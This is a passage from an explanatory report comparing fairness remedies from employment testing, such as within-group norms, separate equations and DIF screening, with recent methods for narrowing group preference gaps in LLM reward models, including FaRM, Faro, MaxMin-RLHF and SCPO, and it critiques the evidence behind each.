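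This made it possible to refer the same share of every group. Without an adjustment, small average differences between groups can produce very unequal hiring. Under a federal guideline, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. According to Portland State University's course outline *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations is enough to put a group below this threshold when an employer hires the top 10% of the majority.

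Within-group norms do not correct predictions. In the hiring example, they add one standard deviation to every minority applicant's score. The employer would then hire 200 minority applicants, of whom 55% would do well, compared with 67% of the majority applicants hired. In Darlington's terms, the employer accepts a minority applicant whose expected performance is up to 0.3 standard deviations lower than a majority applicant's.

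A committee of the National Academy of Sciences nevertheless recommended in 1989 that the service keep adjusting scores. It estimated that the GATB correlated with job performance at only about 0.3, so unadjusted scores would wrongly screen out a larger share of capable minority workers. This reasoning is close to Cole's idea of fairness. In the example, within-group norms lead to 200 minority hires, and Cole's rule leads to a similar number, 184.

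Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids anyone selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out within-group norms in hiring, and separate equations that change applicants' scores by group. The section doesn't cover college admissions or adjustments for age or disability, and it doesn't stop an employer from studying how well a test predicts each group's performance.

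The ban concerns tests of people, so it does not directly affect a reward model that ranks chatbot responses, but it would matter for an LLM judge that scores job applicants.

### What the remedies would require of a reward model

The table ranks the remedies by how strongly test results support them as ways to improve predictions for a group. A low-ranked remedy can still be a reasonable way to pursue another aim, such as equal hiring rates.

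| Remedy, best supported first | Reason for its place | What a reward model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Added predictors | Narrowed several gaps by 30–50%, though they widened one | Measures of what the reward misses, such as warmth, or the user's past ratings |
| Separate equations | Remove a group's average error if there is enough data | The user's group, and many choices from each group |
| More reliable scores | The effect is predictable but often small | Several scores per response, with independent errors |
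| A repaired outcome | Essential if the outcome is biased, but can move the gap either way | Clear questions and repeated judgements from members of each group |
| Partial invariance | Works if most questions are sound | Several ratings per response, some of which mean the same to everyone |
| DIF screening | Finds faulty questions but barely changes averages | Pairs that many people in each group have judged, and a panel to review them |
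| Golden Rule | Made tests less reliable without consistently improving prediction | Pairs chosen because groups answer them alike |
| Within-group norms | Equalise selection rates, but usually worsen prediction | A separate score scale for each group |

Separate equations for each group rank high even though employers can't use them, because the objections to them were legal and moral. Those objections are weaker for a chatbot, since giving one user a preferred answer doesn't take a job from another. But fitting a separate line for each group wouldn't change the order of responses if the slopes were positive. To predict different choices, the reward model must weight qualities such as warmth or length differently for each group. It would then treat everyone in a group alike, although people within a group differ a great deal.

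Within-group norms wouldn't change the order of responses either, but they could help when a developer applies one cut-off to several languages. The reward model that passed far more Ukrainian responses than English ones would pass equal shares of both if the developer ranked each language's responses separately. This would be a mistake if the responses really were better in one language.

Averaging the scores of several reward models can make them more reliable, but it removes only the errors that the models don't share. If the models were trained on similar preference data, they may all give too little weight to the same qualities, and averaging won't correct that.

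When applied to reward models, DIF screening and the Golden Rule could remove preferences that the model needs to learn. They don't carry this risk in testing, where a maths question has a correct answer and a difference between equally able groups may point to a fault in the question. A pair of chatbot responses has no correct answer, so a difference may be a real preference. Suppose gardeners and anglers judge the same 20 pairs and disagree on five. The reward model's choices match the gardeners' on all five, and match both groups' on 11 of the other 15. Its agreement rate is 80% for gardeners and 55% for anglers. If the developer deletes the five disputed pairs, both rates become 73%. The gap disappears from the audit, but the reward model predicts anglers' preferences no better than before.

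## What has been tried on reward models, and did it narrow the gap?

Several methods have narrowed a measured gap, but researchers tested some of them only on simulated groups. A gap can also narrow because the reward model gets worse at predicting the preferences of groups it used to predict well. The clearest improvement for real users came from training a reward model further on choices made by people in their own country, but this worked for only one of the two models tested.

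### Penalising unequal scores

After their audit, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It uses pairs of answers to the same controversial question, each written by a language model in the role of a different demographic group, and trains an existing reward model to score the two answers alike. The training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1)-r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2,$$

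where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\theta_0$ for their original values. The second term keeps the model close to the original. Without it, a model that gave every response the same score would be a perfect solution.

The agreement gaps below are averages over the nine attributes in the PRISM audit, which uses real users' choices. The other rows show accuracy on a standard reward model benchmark.

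| | Gemma model (2B), before and after | Llama model (3B), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap (points) | 5.9 → 3.4 | 5.5 → 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4% → 88.8% | 91.6% → 81.8% |
| Harder chat | 40.8% → 37.8% | 84.9% → 73.9% |
| Safety | 49.9% → 45.4% | 92.7% → 87.5% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% → 71.1% | 94.5% → 86.1% |

The gap shrank by more than 40%, but the Llama model's accuracy fell by 5 to 11 points in every category. Li and colleagues write that agreement rose for groups whose preferences the model had predicted poorly and sometimes fell for groups whose preferences it had predicted well. The average gap can't show how much each change contributed. A reward model that scored responses at random would agree with every group about half the time, and a rough calculation from PRISM's group sizes suggests its average gap would also be about three points. Li and colleagues also tried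 several values of $\lambda$ and reported the model that did best on the test data, which overstates the result.

FaRM aims to equalize scores, which is a different goal from predicting preferences accurately. If religious users prefer a religious answer and secular users a secular one, a reward model that scores both answers equally does no better than chance at predicting either group's choice. Equal scores may still suit a developer who wants a chatbot to be neutral on religion.

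The training could even create differences in slope. In the Llama model, the typical difference in reward between two groups' answers fell from about 1.6 points to 0.7. If the training compresses rewards more on controversial questions than on others, a one-point difference in reward will correspond to a stronger preference on those questions, and groups that ask more of them will have steeper slopes.

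### Constraining the model's predictions

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add constraints to the usual Bradley–Terry training. Their method, Faro, calculates the average probability that the reward model gives to the response each user actually chose:

$$q_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})\mid \text{group } i\big].$$

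Training then minimises the ordinary loss while keeping every group's $q_i$ within a set distance of a reference group's. A penalty grows while a group violates its limit. Choi and colleagues call this demographic parity, which usually means equal scores or equal selection rates. But $q_i$ depends on what the users chose, so the constraint is closer to requiring equal agreement with each group's choices.

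The constraint doesn't guarantee equal agreement, however. Suppose a reward model ranks 70% of gardeners' pairs correctly, giving the chosen response a probability of 0.7 when the model is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. The average probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. For anglers the model ranks only 60% of pairs correctly, but its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average is again 0.58. The constraint is met, although the agreement rates are ten points apart. The slopes differ even more, at 1 for gardeners and about 0.18 for anglers, because the model is far too confident about anglers. Choi and colleagues state that their constraint puts an upper bound on the gap in right-or-wrong predictions, which this example contradicts. The ordinary loss penalizes such overconfidence but doesn't rule it out.

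A second version, equalised odds, requires the model to be equally confident across groups when it is right, and equally confident across groups when it is wrong. This version also allows the model to be right more often for one group. A third version compares groups only among people who share another attribute, such as age.

Choi and colleagues also offer a proof that fairness carries over from the reward model to the chatbot trained on it. They compare two policies that start from the same model and train with the same $\beta$, but only one trains on the constrained reward. According to their theorem, that policy's group gap is no larger than the other's, apart from a small error term. They argue that because both policies maximise the same kind of objective, a fairer reward can't produce a less fair policy.

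Whether this is true depends on how one measures the policy's gap. The best policy for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A fair reward model yields a fair policy if fairness is measured by how far training raised or lowered each response's probability, because by that measure the policy reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. The theorem can fail if the measure is how often users get responses they like, which also depends on the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

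For example, suppose gardeners always prefer response A and anglers always prefer B, with $\beta = 1$. The starting model writes A 27% of the time. Gardeners make up 73% of the labellers, so ordinary training gives A a reward one point higher than B. That reward is very unequal, but it moves the policy to 50% A, so each group gets its preferred response half the time. A reward that fully satisfies the constraint scores A and B equally, which leaves the policy unchanged, so anglers get their preferred response 73% of the time and gardeners 27%.

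The paper also proves that training can increase the policy's gap by at most $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. This bound is uninformative once $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ reaches 0.5, because it is then at least 1, the largest gap possible.

Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and tested them on BBQ, the set of questions about stereotypes. With the demographic parity constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini, and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points.

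These comparisons are with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from the training data. BBQ also tests how a model treats the people a question is about, so the results don't show whether Faro predicts new PRISM users' choices more evenly across groups. In a better comparison, which used census data to predict whether people had jobs, the gap between groups fell from 3.7 points to 0.7 and accuracy rose slightly. That is encouraging for the method, but it doesn't show whether the gap would also narrow when predicting preferences.

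### Putting the worst-off group first

Instead of equalising anything in the reward model, some researchers change whom the chatbot's training tries to please. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, first prove that a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices must differ from the best one for group $u$ by at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D},$$

where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the data, $\epsilon$ is how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features that the model uses. With two groups, this minimum error is nine times as large for a 10% minority as for the 90% majority.

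Their method fits several reward models at once. It assigns each labeller to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. The policy then maximises the result for whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews without regard to length. MaxMin is designed to correct this problem.

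Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine each group's zero point. Suppose gardeners' rewards for A and B are 4 and 2, and anglers' are 1 and 3. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the MaxMin policy writes B 75% of the time, which gives both groups an average of 2.5. Now add 3 to both of the anglers' rewards. This changes none of their predicted choices, but the MaxMin policy switches to writing A every time. A developer needs another assumption to fix the zero points, and the policy depends on which assumption they choose.

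Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this problem by comparing prediction losses, which depend only on differences in reward. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The prompt includes the user's group, and training repeatedly gives more weight to groups with higher losses. In tests on global opinion data, this reduced the imbalance in losses between groups and improved results for the worst-served groups. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on these groups may lower average performance.

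A group can have a high loss without being badly served, though, because its members may answer less consistently. If people in one group report the opposite of their real preference 10% of the time, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.33. At 20%, the minimum is 0.50. The method would keep adding weight to the less consistent group even when there was nothing left to learn about it.

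Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities that supplied between 1% and 20% of the data. MaxMin served the minority worse as its share shrank, and came close to parity with the majority only at about 20%. That figure is specific to the experiment, because a separate reward model is limited by the number of comparisons from the group. Its error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number. A 1% minority supplies 100 comparisons in a dataset of 10,000, but 10,000 in a dataset of a million.

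The proposed fix is to model each group's reward parameters as $\theta_u = Bw_u$, where everyone's data determine the shared features in $B$ and the group's own data mainly determine the weights $w_u$. For example, the model might learn to recognise clear writing from everybody's choices, and then need only a few choices from the minority to estimate how much that group values it.

The table shows the minority's average score in two simulated tasks. The bottom row is what MaxMin achieves when it has the true rewards.

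| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews: MaxMin | Film reviews: shared features | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing features helped at every minority share of the data in the film reviews, but in maths it did worse than MaxMin when that share was 15% or 20%. The maths results are also erratic. MaxMin's score fell from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority supplied five times as much of the data, a far larger change than the published error margins of 0.002 to 0.004 would suggest. Retraining the same model might well give different numbers. The table also omits the majority's scores, so it doesn't show whether they fell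 when the minority's rose.

The simulated groups' preferences are formulas, such as 30% brevity and 70% positivity, so these results don't show how well reward models predict real people's preferences. Even with a perfect reward model for every group, a single chatbot policy has to compromise between the groups.

### Separate reward models

A developer who knows or can infer the user's group doesn't have to compromise between groups' preferences. Using a separate reward model for each group can change how responses are ranked, which fitting a separate regression line for each person can't do.

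Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. Twenty preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. They sorted the raters into three clusters by the content and length of the responses each rater chose, then trained a simple reward model for each cluster.

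| Group | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The rise in overall accuracy is too large to be chance, but the single reward model was a weak baseline, since guessing would have scored 50%. The narrowing of the gap is much less certain. Only a quarter of the raters were in the test set, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group. With so few, chance alone would produce a gap of around nine points between the best- and worst-scoring of three groups that were predicted equally well. The group that the single model predicted best also became the one predicted worst. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to the majority's dominance, but their simulation had no majority, because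 each group had the same number of raters.

Methods that infer groups need several choices linked to each person. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that no number of pooled comparisons is enough, alone, to determine both the sizes of conflicting groups and what each group prefers. For example, if 60% of choices favor A, it could be that 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do, or that each person chooses A 60% of the time.

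Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used real groups. They took PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and trained a reward model for each country, holding back 15% of the users for testing. Their method, SCPO, concentrates on pairs where an existing "global" reward model disagrees with the user, but gives less weight to strong disagreements. The weight is

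$$W = \min\!\big(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\,1\big),$$

where the rewards come from the global model and $\beta$ here controls how quickly the weight falls. With $\beta = 1$, a pair that the global model gets wrong by half a point has a weight of 0.61. If it is wrong by three points, the weight is 0.05.

The gaps in this table are calculated from the published accuracies for each country.

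| Starting model | Further training | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | None | 58.6% | Mexico, 51.6% | South Africa, 64.1% | 12 |
| OpenAssistant | Ordinary | 62.1% | Australia, 59.9% | Israel, 66.0% | 6 |
| OpenAssistant | SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | Chile, 59.9% | Israel, 67.8% | 8 |
| Tülu 3 | None | 62.6% | Mexico, 51.6% | Canada, 68.8% | 17 |
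| Tülu 3 | Ordinary | 62.9% | Mexico, 52.2% | Canada, 69.6% | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | SCPO, tuned | 61.8% | Mexico, 53.6% | Australia, 65.6% | 12 |

For the OpenAssistant model, ordinary training on each country's choices halved the gap and raised average accuracy by 3.6 points. SCPO added another 1.3 points on average but left a slightly wider gap. For the newer and larger Tülu 3 model, ordinary training changed little. SCPO narrowed the gap, but mostly because accuracy for Canada fell from 68.8% to 63.3%, while accuracy for Mexico rose by only two points.

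The test sets are small. The published percentages for Mexico imply that its test set has 122 pairs, about as many as three people produce, so the accuracy measured there has a standard error of at least 4.5 points. Oh and colleagues left out the United States and Britain because they treat those countries' opinions as the majority's. The results therefore don't show how far accuracy for any of the seven countries still lags behind accuracy for those two.

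Giving strong disagreements less weight is also risky, because they may come from a serious failure to understand a group rather than from careless answers. Among test pairs that the original OpenAssistant model had ranked wrongly, ordinary training corrected 27% and tuned SCPO corrected 29%. Training only on disagreements, without the weights, corrected 63%, but overall accuracy fell to 47% because the model now got many of the other pairs wrong.

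Zhang, Lin and colleagues built P-GenRM, a reward model that adapts to each user. It uses three of a user's past choices to write a description of what the user seems to want and a weighted list of criteria for scoring new responses. To check whether it was also accurate for users with unusual preferences, they sorted the descriptions into 50 clusters and averaged accuracy over clusters, so that small clusters counted as much as large ones.

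On PRISM, P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.3% over all pairs and 65.2% averaged over clusters. For an ordinary reward model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, the figures were 63.4% and 60.6%. So the ordinary model was less accurate on small clusters than on large ones, and P-GenRM apparently wasn't. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, but half the clusters had 105 pairs or fewer, and sampling error could explain the whole spread.

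This is the best evidence that personalisation can help people with uncommon tastes, but the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users. They aren't demographic groups, so the model could do equally well in every cluster and still predict one ethnic group's choices worse than another's. P-GenRM also depends on having enough of each user's past choices. On another dataset, its accuracy was 60% with one past choice per user and 73% with three. Adding criteria inferred from similar users raised accuracy on PRISM, but relying on similar users alone lowered it to 58%.

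### Old remedies in a new form

Most of these methods resemble something that testing organisations or psychologists had already considered.

| Method | What it tries to equalise | Closest idea in testing | Evidence from real members of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaRM | Scores of answers written for different groups | The Golden Rule | Agreement gaps on PRISM |
| Faro | Average probability given to users' choices | Parity rules for selection | Trained on PRISM users' choices, but tested on stereotypes |
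| MaxMin and shared features | Nothing directly; raises the worst-off group's reward | Decision theory, with a stated priority | None |
| Group-robust optimisation | Nothing directly; lowers the worst group's loss | No close match | Opinion data, not choices between chatbot responses |
| Clustered reward models | Nothing directly; fits each cluster | Separate equations | None |
| Country-specific reward models | Nothing directly; fits each country | Separate equations | Accuracy on PRISM, by country |
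| P-GenRM | Nothing directly; fits each user | Added predictors | Accuracy on PRISM, but by cluster |

FaRM makes scores more equal but reduces accuracy, a trade-off that testing organisations regretted in the Golden Rule. But FaRM did narrow the gap it targeted, while the Golden Rule's effect was inconsistent.

Petersen and Novick wanted employers to state openly whose outcomes matter and by how much, and MaxMin comes closer to that. It gives complete priority to the worst-off group, however small that group's gain and however large everyone else's loss. A developer could give the worst-off group less priority, but no experiment can show how much is right.

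In testing, adding predictors and using separate equations were the best-supported ways to improve predictions, and their counterparts also look most promising for reward models. These counterparts give the model more information about what people want, whereas FaRM removes some. The experiments with demographic prompts showed that naming a user's group isn't enough. The country-specific models instead learned from people's actual choices, and P-GenRM did the same for individuals.

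None of these studies compares the groups' regression lines before and after the remedy. This omission matters most for Faro and FaRM, because both change the size of reward differences, so they could narrow an agreement gap while making the slopes less equal.
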